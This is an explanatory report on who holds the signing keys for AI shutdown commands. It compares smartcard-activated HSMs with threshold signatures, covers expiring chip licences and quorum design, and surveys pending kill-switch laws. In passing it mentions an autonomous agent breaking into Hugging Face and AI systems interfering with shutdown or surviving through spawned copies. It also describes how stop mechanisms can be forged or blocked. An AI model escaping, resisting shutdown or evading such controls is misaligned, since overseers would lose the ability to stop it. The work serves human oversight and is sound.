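# Sharing control of an AI stop key: smartcard-activated hardware compared with threshold signatures

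## What a stop key is and two ways to share control of it

A stop key is a private signing key whose signature makes AI systems, or the chips they run on, accept an order to halt. A stop command is the signed order, which names the systems it applies to. Whoever controls the key can switch off every machine that accepts its signature, which might mean one company's chatbot or several data centres. That is too much power to leave with one person, and there are two ways for a group to share it. One keeps the key inside a tamper-resistant device that works only when enough members of the group present their smartcards. The other gives each member a piece of the key, and the members sign jointly from wherever they are without putting the pieces together.

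### How a signed command works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, a private key, which is a very large random number, and a public key calculated from it. A computer can do this calculation in a fraction of a second, but there is no publicly known practical way to reverse it on a conventional machine. In the elliptic-curve schemes common today, the private key is a number *k* of roughly 256 bits, and the public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself *k* times.

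Signing uses the private key and a message to produce a signature, a short string of bytes. Checking uses the public key, the message and the signature to determine whether the signature is valid. If someone changes "halt cluster 14" to "halt cluster 15", the old signature fails the check. Because the public key can't be used to sign messages, a manufacturer can put the same public key into a million chips without giving the owner of any one chip the power to stop the rest.

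To issue a stop, someone drafts a command that lists the systems it covers and includes a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can record the message and replay it later. The command is then signed with the private key. The command and signature can travel over any network, even an insecure one, because neither is secret. Each receiver checks that the signature is valid against its stored public key, that the command lists it, and that the nonce is new. It halts if all three checks pass and otherwise ignores the command, regardless of the sender's rank.

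The check proves that the private key produced the signature, but not who used the key, so a thief with a copy can sign as validly as the rightful holder. A signature can stop only a machine built to check for one. An attacker who can delete the check from a chip's firmware, or swap in a different public key, does not need to steal the private key.

### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutoffs at several levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure under an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who need not be the technology's developer or owner. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. On the network,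 an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many; in the infrastructure, the options range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre. The right choice depends on the incident. Blocking addresses or restricting access may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broad measures at once and coordination among more people.

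Many of these actions need no stop key. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thought a global cutoff was almost impossible. Signed commands are useful between those two cases, when the people deciding are far from the machines, the machines belong to several owners, and each machine has to verify an order within seconds. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described to Hall a reverse version in which each data-center chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. If the authorities sign those messages, they act as expiring permissions, and a system halts by itself when its last one runs out. Someone has to hold the key that signs these messages too.

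Other researchers doubt that a switch is the right way to think about stopping an AI. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described to Hall an "ecosystem of actions" that depends on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond, and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the single-switch idea reductive. Both have a point, because a stop key can only establish whether an order is genuine. It doesn't help anyone detect an incident or judge whether it warrants a halt, however well custody of the key is managed.

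### Forged stops and blocked stops

Suppose one security officer keeps the private key on a laptop. A burglar who copies the file can halt every receiver, and so can the officer, acting on a grudge or under threat. Either would be making a forged stop, which is a valid stop signature made without proper authority. Copying the key leaves the original in place, so the first sign of the theft may be the halt.

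Suppose the organisation has properly decided to stop a system, but the officer is on a long flight, has lost the laptop, or thinks the decision is wrong and refuses. This is a blocked stop, meaning a properly decided stop that cannot be signed because too few keyholders can or will act. A keyholder is any person or organisation holding a card or key share that counts towards a decision. A stop is not forged if authorised people misjudge the danger and halt a harmless system, and it is not blocked if a signed command never arrives because a network is down.

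Feldgoise and colleagues observe that broader interventions bring more collateral disruption, so a forged stop does more damage if the key can shut down a whole data centre than if it can only suspend a single account, and the more powerful key is more attractive to a saboteur. Lost laptops can block a stop and, less obviously, so can reluctant keyholders. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs. If every keyholder is paid by the company whose product would be shut down, reluctance may be a likelier obstacle than absence.

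Giving copies of the key to five people makes a blocked stop much less likely, but it also gives thieves five targets, and one stolen copy is enough to forge a stop. The usual solution is an M-of-N quorum, in which any M of the N keyholders can issue a stop but fewer cannot. Under a 3-of-5 rule, forging a stop takes three corrupt or compromised keyholders. Blocking a stop also takes three, because the remaining two are too few to issue it.

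### Splitting a secret into shares

Cutting a key's digits into pieces is a poor way to require a quorum, because anyone who holds half the digits has far less left to guess, and losing any piece destroys the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems and is now the standard form of secret sharing. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

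Take a 2-of-3 quorum and a very small secret, the number 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The person dealing the shares hides the secret as the height of a line at *x* = 0 and picks the slope at random. Here the slope is 3, and the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

Keyholder 1 receives f(1) = 10. Keyholder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and keyholder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. The dealer then destroys the line.

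Say keyholders 1 and 3 want the secret back. They need the height at *x* = 0 of the only line through their two points, and they get it by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. Keyholder 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and keyholder 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 1. The first weight is therefore 3 × 6 = 18, which becomes 7, and the second is −6, which becomes 5. Then

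7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 8 × 11 + 7

and the remainder, 7, is the secret. The weights depend only on which keyholders turn up, so they can be public. For keyholders 1 and 2 they are 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 again leaves 7.

Keyholder 1 alone knows that the line passes through height 10 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret there is exactly one slope that fits:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
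|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that would give share 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, so all eleven secrets remain as likely as they were before keyholder 1 received the share. A faster computer would not help keyholder 1, because the share alone contains no information about the secret. This requires all eleven slopes to be equally likely. If the dealer avoided slope 0 because it looked too simple, keyholder 1 could rule out 10 as the secret.

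Real systems replace 11 with a prime of about 256 bits. A larger quorum needs a higher-degree curve, such as a parabola for three keyholders or a cubic for four.

Secret sharing by itself protects a key only while nobody is using it. To sign anything, the keyholders must combine their shares on a computer, which then holds the whole key and could keep a copy. The two designs deal with this risk differently.

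### A guarded key and a key that is never whole

In the first design, the key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it internally. Each keyholder has a smartcard, normally with a PIN. To sign a stop command, at least M keyholders bring their cards to a ceremony, a scripted and witnessed meeting at the device. They insert their cards to unlock the HSM, an operator sends it the command, and it returns a signature. In some products the cards hold Shamir shares of a secret that unlocks the stored key, while in others they are credentials that the device's software counts to check that enough keyholders are present. The signing key for the root of the internet's domain name system has been protected this way for years.

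In the second design, the keyholders don't have to meet, because their computers can produce a signature jointly. The computers first run distributed key generation, a protocol that gives each one its own key share and a common public key without any of them seeing the private key. When a stop is needed, M keyholders check the command, each on their own machine, and each machine computes a signature share from its key share. A coordinator, the machine that passes messages between them, combines these shares into a single threshold signature, which a receiver checks like any other signature. The weighted sum in the example suggests why this can work. Keyholder 1 can compute 7 × 10 and keyholder 3 can compute 5 × 5 separately, so they only need to combine their results in the final addition. Some signature schemes have the same additive structure, which protocols such as FROST use to add up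 pieces of a signature instead of pieces of the secret.

The central difference is whether the whole key ever exists in one place. With an HSM it does, and usually in more than one, since a careful operator keeps a second device at another site in case the first burns down. Any one of those complete keys is mathematically sufficient to sign. Only the device's casing and software enforce the quorum, so an attacker who defeats them needs no cards. With a threshold signature, the mathematics of signing requires the quorum, and a thief with M − 1 shares is in principle no closer to signing than someone who has only the public key. However, several machines must run an intricate protocol correctly, and a flaw in it can leak the key. The protection is also weaker if the group skips distributed key generation and has one trusted dealer create and split the key, because the whole key then exists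 on the dealer's computer, even if only briefly.

### Shutdown powers in Congress and California

Lawmakers have begun to write shutdown powers for AI, but so far they have not addressed the keys. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The bill would direct the homeland security secretary to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. In the draft dated 13 July, those rules would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than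 $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year.

The secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does $100 million of damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. Interference matters for custody because the system being shut down may itself be one of the attackers trying to block the stop. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

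Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended. The report also points to a gap in the bill, which does not count incidents during structured testing, even though the Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model.

California started later but has moved in a similar direction. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to submit recommendations, including on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would continually verify. Newsom published the results on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*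 (2026) lists verified shutdown protocols at the companies and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

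Neither the draft bill nor the executive order mentions signing keys or who should hold them. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) lists who pulls the trigger among the questions that remain "dangerously unclear". The bill specifies who may order a stop, but the company's own staff would carry it out, and a single administrator's password might well satisfy the requirement for a technical capability. If the company refused, the secretary could impose fines after notice and a hearing, while the system kept running. A quorum with enough keyholders outside the company could sign a stop, or forge one, without the company's consent, so the number of outsiders and exactly what their signature can halt matter as much as the choice of hardware or protocol.

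## Deciding what the key signs and how many keyholders must agree

Before choosing hardware or a protocol, an organisation has to decide whether its key will sign commands to stop the AI or expiring permissions for it to run. If the key signs stop commands, too many absent keyholders can block a stop command, and thieves who take enough cards or key shares can issue one. If it signs expiring permissions, the same absences stop the AI when the current permission expires, and the thieves can keep it running.

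### Halting by signing and halting by not signing

When three of five keyholders must agree, a power cut that puts three out of reach leaves too few to sign anything. If the key signs stop commands, the remaining two can't halt the system, however dangerous it becomes. If the key signs permissions to run, they can't renew the current permission, so the system halts when that permission expires, even if everybody wanted it to continue. Theft also has opposite effects in the two designs.

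| What goes wrong | The key signs stop commands | The key signs expiring permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Too few keyholders act | The system keeps running | The system halts when its permission runs out |
| A thief gains use of the key | The thief can halt the system | The thief can keep the system running after a decision to stop it |
| The machine's owner cuts the connection | The system keeps running | The system halts when its permission runs out |
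| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can order a halt | Nobody can prevent one |

The main argument for permissions is that an owner can block a stop command by cutting the connection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose AI chips that enforce rules on their own use from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They conclude that a licence with a time limit is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. A smuggler will not pass on a command to stop stolen chips, but a supervised company probably will, and the command can then take effect at once instead of when a permission expires.

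The harm an accidental halt would do matters too. A training run can resume from a saved copy, but a hospital using a model may not be able to wait. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report in a series of three, suggests requiring continuing approval for chips used for research, while letting chips that run finished models fall back to a basic set of permitted uses.

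### What a stop command must contain

A signature covers a particular string of bytes, so a receiver can rely only on what those bytes contain. A stop command needs at least five fields.

| Field | Contents | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The chips, clusters or models to halt | Someone uses an order meant for one cluster to halt another |
| Scope | The action required, and whether it extends to copies and sub-agents | An operator treats a brief suspension as a full shutdown, or a system survives through its copies |
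| Time | When the quorum signed, including the year | Someone replays a recording years later |
| Counter or nonce | A number that no other order carries | Someone replays the order minutes later, after a restart |
| Expiry | When receivers must start rejecting the order | Someone keeps a signed order and releases it after the reason for it has passed |

The FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015), a settlement between the US communications regulator and a broadcaster, describes how a syndicated radio show set off false emergency alerts in several states by playing an old recording. In October 2014, the show played the activation code from a national alert test held in November 2011. Some stations' equipment did not check the date, so it treated the code as a live presidential alert and retransmitted it to other stations. iHeart paid a $1 million penalty. The code had no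 signature, but a signature alone would not have prevented this, because a recording of a signed message includes its signature.

In *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), the FCC asks whether signatures on these older broadcast codes should cover the year, which the codes leave out. It also proposes that stations reject newer, internet-based alerts that have no signature. Current rules only require stations to reject alerts with invalid signatures, so a forger can leave the signature off. A receiver of stop commands needs to reject unsigned commands from the start.

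Thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency platform, on 1 April 2026, partly because signed approvals did not expire. Any two of five signers could approve an administrative action. According to BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, the thieves induced two of them to sign malicious orders in advance, using a feature that kept the orders valid indefinitely. Ordinary transactions on the same network lapse after roughly 90 seconds, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. A short expiry would have forced the thieves to use each approval almost as soon as they obtained it. For a stop key, a short expiry would also prevent an organisation from signing stop orders ahead of time and keeping them for an emergency.

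Counters and random nonces both prevent replay, but counters need less memory. With a counter, each order carries a higher number than the one before, and the receiver stores only the highest number it has accepted. With random nonces, it must store every one until the matching order expires. A counter also prevents an old restart order from undoing a newer stop. In either case, the owner must not be able to erase the receiver's memory or change its clock. Moving the clock forward would make a fresh stop order look expired.

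Both ends also have to convert the fields to bytes identically. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a design for signed human decisions about halted AI agents, uses a standard format that fixes field order and how numbers are written. Its receiver also checks that the signer is on a register and that nobody has revoked the signer's authority. Such checks have to run somewhere the AI can't reach. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without verifying who sent it, and argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter or disable.

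Scope is the hardest field to write, because an AI agent may have started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that withdrawing an agent's authority should also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Even then, the people who ordered the stop may not know whether it worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) considers agents that create descendants just before a shutdown, and outside services that offer no way to check whether a task has ended. The paper's protocol reports the result as indeterminate for such services.

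### A chip that needs fresh signatures to keep running

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed circuit-level design for expiring permissions. Petrie argues that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips whose location nobody knows, since they may be behind physical shielding with no internet connection. Each chip therefore has to halt by itself unless it receives fresh authorisation.

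Petrie spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls some simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which travels to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
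4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Each licence is tied to a fresh nonce, so the block can reject an old licence without a clock. Someone trying to bypass the system would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

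The authoriser's public key is built into the circuit during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. An attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal, and an owner can't substitute another key. But keyholders will retire or change jobs during the chip's life, so the group needs a way to replace them while keeping the same private key. If someone steals that key, the chips will go on accepting the thief's licences. Petrie recommends an HSM, a quorum of independent parties and separate keys for different batches of chips, but does not design the custody arrangements. The blocks check signatures made with a common algorithm called ECDSA, which limits the protocols a group can use to sign jointly.

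Nobody has deployed this design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes hardware off-switches as needing research and development. It rates a related idea, requiring several parties to sign before a training run starts, as speculative because it has no prototype.

An earlier design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), needs only new firmware on chips with suitable security features. Each licence names one chip, carries a licence number and permits a set number of clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a licence prevents misuse. The signature prevents counterfeits, the device number stops an owner from using one licence on many chips, and a rising licence number stops a chip from using the same licence twice. Owners could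 still save up licences and use them after a regulator stopped issuing more, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that they have used their old licences before granting new ones.

### Two billion signatures a day

To estimate the chance of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. Those figures also give the signing load:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000 signatures a day

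That is about 23,000 licences a second. (The total over five years is 3.65 trillion. Petrie's footnote mistakenly gives 36 trillion, which overstates the risk of a repeated nonce tenfold, but the risk is negligible either way.) With 10,000 blocks per chip, the load would be about 230,000 licences a second.

The firmware design uses one licence per chip and needs far fewer signatures. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A million chips would still need between one and two signatures every second.

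A human quorum cannot sign each licence, even though engineers could cut the number of signatures by having it sign a summary of many nonces at once. Chips restart at all hours and need a new licence each time, and keyholders would have nothing to judge in a summary of a million random numbers. The quorum can instead authorise another key to sign the licences, or approve the policy under which machines issue them.

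To authorise another key, the quorum signs a certificate that, for example, lets key B license the chips in batch 7 until 31 March. Servers holding key B then do the routine signing. A chip checks the certificate against its built-in public key and the licence against key B, so it makes two signature checks where Petrie's block makes one. The internet's domain name system delegates signing in the same way. Its operator's page, *DNSSEC Information*, lists a ceremony scheduled for 12 August 2026 to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year, so one meeting covers three months of routine signing.

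The quorum approves a policy by signing the rules that the chips enforce. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second report in the series, gives an example in which *k* of *n* parties approve each update. Every licence then specifies the oldest version of the rules that a chip may still use. Replacing the rules completely might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could change a number within an agreed range. The licence period determines how soon a change takes effect, since an owner with a three-month licence can ignore new rules for three months.

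Delegation leaves the servers as a weak point. Someone who steals key B can keep chips running until its certificate expires, and one administrator who switches the servers off can eventually halt every chip without any keyholder's agreement. Backup servers under separate operators would help. So would licences that last for days, which Petrie recommends in case of network failures, although longer licences also delay an intended stop. A good compromise is for the quorum to send the servers a command to stop issuing licences. The keyholders sign once, and the chips halt as their licences run out. If the servers' operator ignores the command, the certificate's expiry date still limits how long the chips can run.

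### Choosing the quorum

If the key signs stop commands, any M dishonest keyholders can forge a stop, and any N − M + 1 can block one, because only M − 1 people remain to sign. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two refusals still leave five people to sign.) Raising M by one means that forging takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer. Making both harder requires more keyholders.

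In an emergency, whether keyholders can be reached usually matters more than whether they would refuse. Suppose there are seven keyholders, and each independently has a 0.6 chance of responding in time. A 3-of-7 quorum fails if fewer than three respond. The chances of zero, one and two responses are 0.2%, 1.7% and 7.7%, so the quorum succeeds 90.4% of the time.

| Quorum | Keyholders needed to forge a stop | Keyholders needed to block a stop | Chance that enough respond |
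|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-7 | 2 | 6 | 98.1% |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 90.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 71.0% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 42.0% |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 | 15.9% |

The 5-of-7 rule's poor result here depends heavily on the 0.6 chance that each keyholder responds. If a duty rota raised that chance to 0.9, the same rule would succeed 97.4% of the time. An organisation that fears forged stops may do better to pay for the rota than to lower M.

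With expiring permissions, the last column gives the chance of renewing a permission on one attempt. Renewals can start days ahead and allow several attempts, so a strict quorum is less of a problem. But any three members of a 5-of-7 group can halt everything by refusing to sign, and can demand concessions in return for their signatures. *International Security Applications* considers letting a smaller group extend the current rules when the full group can't agree on new ones. Members of that smaller group could, however, publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. The paper suggests keeping each party's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't produce conflicting approvals, but leaves the details for further research.

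### When keyholders fail together

The percentages in the table assume that keyholders' absences are independent, which is rarely true of colleagues. An employer can order all its staff not to sign, a court can bind everyone in one country, and a network failure can cut off everyone on that network. The emergency itself may also prevent keyholders from signing. The FCC asks how likely alerting authorities are to lose access to their signing certificates during a disaster or a widespread internet disruption, which is also when they would most need to send a warning.

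Suppose all seven keyholders depend on one network that works 75% of the time, and each responds with probability 0.8 when it does. Each person's overall chance of responding is still 0.6, but the 3-of-7 quorum now succeeds only 74.6% of the time, down from 90.4% when responses were independent, and no choice of M can raise the figure above 75%. The 5-of-7 quorum improves from 42.0% to 63.9%, because sharing a network also makes keyholders more likely to be available at the same time. Individual response rates are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the organisation has to call everyone at once, without warning, and count who answers.

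Shared systems also make theft easier. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of compromising each of seven keyholders, the chance of compromising at least three, enough to forge a stop, is about 0.4%. But if three keyholders work for one company and a single administrator's account gives access to all their key shares, a thief with a 5% chance of stealing that account has at least a 5% chance of forging a stop.

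A group should therefore count the organisations that control its keyholders as well as the keyholders. *International Security Applications* notes that a state could divide its votes among several representatives but would have reason to make them vote as a bloc. No employer or government should control M keyholders, who could forge a stop, or N − M + 1, who could block one. For a 3-of-7 or 5-of-7 quorum, each organisation should therefore control at most two keyholders, which requires at least four organisations. The same limit should apply to any login system or network that several keyholders share. Even if keyholders have separate employers, one attacker can still deceive several of them, as happened to two of the five signers at Drift.

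## Setting up and running a smartcard-activated key

A quorum rule needs equipment and a routine that enforce it. The best-documented key kept in a card-activated HSM is the one that signs the root of the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which the nonprofit ICANN staffs and houses, has managed a root key since 2010. Verisign, which maintains the root's records, does the everyday signing with keys that the root key has signed. Servers worldwide store the public half of the root key, much as AI chips would store the public half of a stop key.

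### Two sites, two safes and seven people

IANA keeps HSMs holding the root key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has a ceremony room adjoining a locked cage that contains two safes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the equipment safe holds the HSMs and encrypted backups. The credentials safe holds deposit boxes, each containing one officer's cards. Opening a box takes two metal keys, the officer's own and a guard key that fits every box.

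| Role | Who fills it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | The script and the guard key |
| Internal witness | Staff | Half of the access to the cage, and the record of any departure from the script |
| First safe controller | Staff | The combination of the equipment safe |
| Second safe controller | Staff | The combination of the credentials safe |
| Crypto officer (seven per site) | Outside volunteers | The key to one deposit box |
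| Recovery key share holder (seven in all) | Outside volunteers | One share of the key that decrypts the backups |

The outsiders come from the internet's technical community and have no ties to ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that no contract obliges them to attend, so IANA tries to bring four officers to each ceremony, although three are enough.

Getting to a working key takes one administrator, one witness, two safe controllers and three officers. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding a dishonest group that could do it below one in a million, if each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest. The figure holds up. Each staff role has two holders at a site, and the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is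 0.0038. Multiplying the four staff roles and the officers gives

0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in three million. But all four staff roles answer to the same employer. If that employer ordered its staff to misuse the key, only the officers would stand in the way, and the chance would rise to 0.38%, about one in 270. Both sites are also in one country. An officer writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, worries that the US government could keep the officers out.

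The officers' cards sit in the employer's own safe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so anyone who drills open three boxes has the cards and their PINs. IANA has a written procedure for forcing a box when an officer loses its key. By 2020 it had drilled out the boxes of two departing officers, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by IANA's head (Davies, 2020).

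Drilling leaves a broken lock, a torn bag and video footage, and IANA relies on that evidence. Davies explains that the design guards mainly against undetected access, because IANA can replace the root key after a break-in it knows about. Detecting a break-in afterwards is not enough for a stop key, because a forged stop takes effect in seconds and chips like those Petrie proposes could never accept a replacement key. Keyholders should at least choose private PINs, and should probably keep their cards away from the site, even though some cards will get lost.

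### Making the key and copying it to the second site

IANA's procedure dates from before its latest change of HSM, but the sequence in the current policy is much the same:

1. Staff compare the serial numbers of the new HSM and its sealed bag with numbers the manufacturer sent separately.
2. The HSM generates a backup key, whose job is to encrypt copies of the signing key, and splits it into seven shares, any five of which rebuild it. Each recovery holder takes a share away in a sealed bag.
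3. The HSM generates the signing key. Staff announce its fingerprint, a short hash, so that witnesses can later confirm that IANA has published the right public key.
4. The HSM exports encrypted copies of the signing key, two for each site. The older Keyper model writes them to smartcards, and the newer Thales Luna model copies them to dedicated backup HSMs.
5. Staff load the key into the other HSMs on site and lock two copies in the equipment safe.
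6. Couriers who hold one of the trusted roles carry the remaining copies to the other site, where staff load them at a later ceremony.

IANA can't use a new key until copies of it are in the safes at both sites. If the couriers lose track of a package, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A chipmaker should likewise wait until copies of a stop key are stored at both sites before building its public half into hardware. Otherwise, a fire at the first site could destroy the private key needed to sign orders for a million chips that have already been made.

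Sealed bags protect everything in storage and transit. Each bag has a serial number, which staff log when they seal it and check when they next open it. The bags don't prevent theft, but they make it hard to swap a card or an HSM without leaving a trace.

### Cards that unlock the key and cards that rebuild it

An officer's card helps to activate an HSM that already contains the root key. A recovery holder's card contains a share of the backup key, which an HSM needs to decrypt a stored copy of the root key. Neither kind of card contains a piece of the root key itself.

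| | Officers' cards | Recovery holders' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Activate an HSM that holds the root key | Rebuild the key that decrypts the backups |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 at each site | 5 of 7 in all |
| Where the cards are | Deposit boxes in the site's credentials safe | Bank boxes or similar, near each holder |
| When IANA needs them | At every ceremony | When both HSMs at a site have lost the key |
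| What a thief would also need | One of IANA's HSMs | An encrypted backup and a compatible HSM |

The recovery cards also provide a second way to use the key. Anyone with five of them, an encrypted backup and a blank HSM of the right model could set up a working signing device and issue new activation cards for it. The effective quorum for a stop key therefore depends on the easier of the two routes. If an organisation requires five cards to sign but only two to restore a backup, two recovery cardholders could use the stop key if they got past whatever protects the backups.

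IANA's recovery quorum is higher than its signing quorum, and the holders are farther apart. If each holder has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that five of the seven are dishonest is about six in a million. A thief would also need the help of staff to reach the backups. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, because losing three shares would make the other four useless.

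The newer HSMs make the division between officers and recovery holders less strict. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that on the Luna a single "domain" key covers both authorisation and backup. ICANN therefore planned to give all 21 outsiders full sets of credentials for activating, administering, auditing and restoring. Under the practice statement, either five officers or five recovery holders can now rebuild the domain key. Credentials for Culpeper also work on the HSMs in El Segundo, so only the metal keys to the boxes still tie an officer to one site.

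Keeping an officer's cards in a box makes the officer easier to replace. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) replaced two officers without changing the root key. Under the procedure, the old officer opens the box, the old and new officers check its contents, and staff change the lock or move the cards to a vacant box.

### A signing ceremony from unpacking to repacking

IANA holds about four ceremonies a year, one for each quarter's keys. The administrator and witness enter the cage with the safe controllers, who open the safes. Each officer and the administrator unlock a box together, and the officer takes out a sealed bag and checks its number. Back in the ceremony room, three cards go into the HSM one at a time, after which it is ready to sign.

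Verisign's request arrives on portable media, since the HSM never connects to a network. The signing software checks that the request follows from the previous one. If it can't confirm this, a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the request's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. The HSM then signs. Staff carry out every technical step while the officers watch. At least three officers must stay as long as the HSM is active.

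One request covers nine slots of about ten days each. The HSM makes a separate signature for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps the next by about 11 days. The same pattern would suit expiring permissions, because a permission could arrive a few days late without halting anything.

Afterwards, staff switch off the HSM, put it and the cards into new bags, log the new numbers and return everything to the safes. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) allowed IANA to erase a retired HSM and send it back to the vendor, but at the El Segundo ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA destroyed two retired HSMs and published a certificate for the critical components.

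The same ceremony came just before a planned change of root key, so the HSM signed four versions of the next quarter's material. The file names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) show one version for going ahead with the change, one for postponing it and two for backing out. The four signing logs all begin within a 16-minute period, about two hours after the ceremony's scheduled start. Preparing alternatives is sensible when only staff can release them and only one can be in force, but signing stop orders in advance would risk the kind of theft that Drift suffered.

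Small departures from the script are normal, and the witness records each one. An officer who took up the post in 2023 wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without a departure.

### Card quorums in commercial devices

Most organisations would buy a quorum feature ready-made. Entrust's nShield and Thales's Luna, two widely used families of HSM, both offer one.

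On an nShield HSM, the organisation creates an operator card set, say 3-of-7, and generates a stop key protected by it. The HSM encrypts the stop key, and the attached computer stores the ciphertext. Each card holds a share of the secret that decrypts the stop key. When three keyholders insert their cards and type their passphrases, the HSM rebuilds the secret, decrypts the stop key and can sign. This is safer than a device that only counts cards, because someone who breaks into an idle nShield still lacks the shares on the cards. An attacker who breaks into the device can use the stop key without the cards only while it is loaded.

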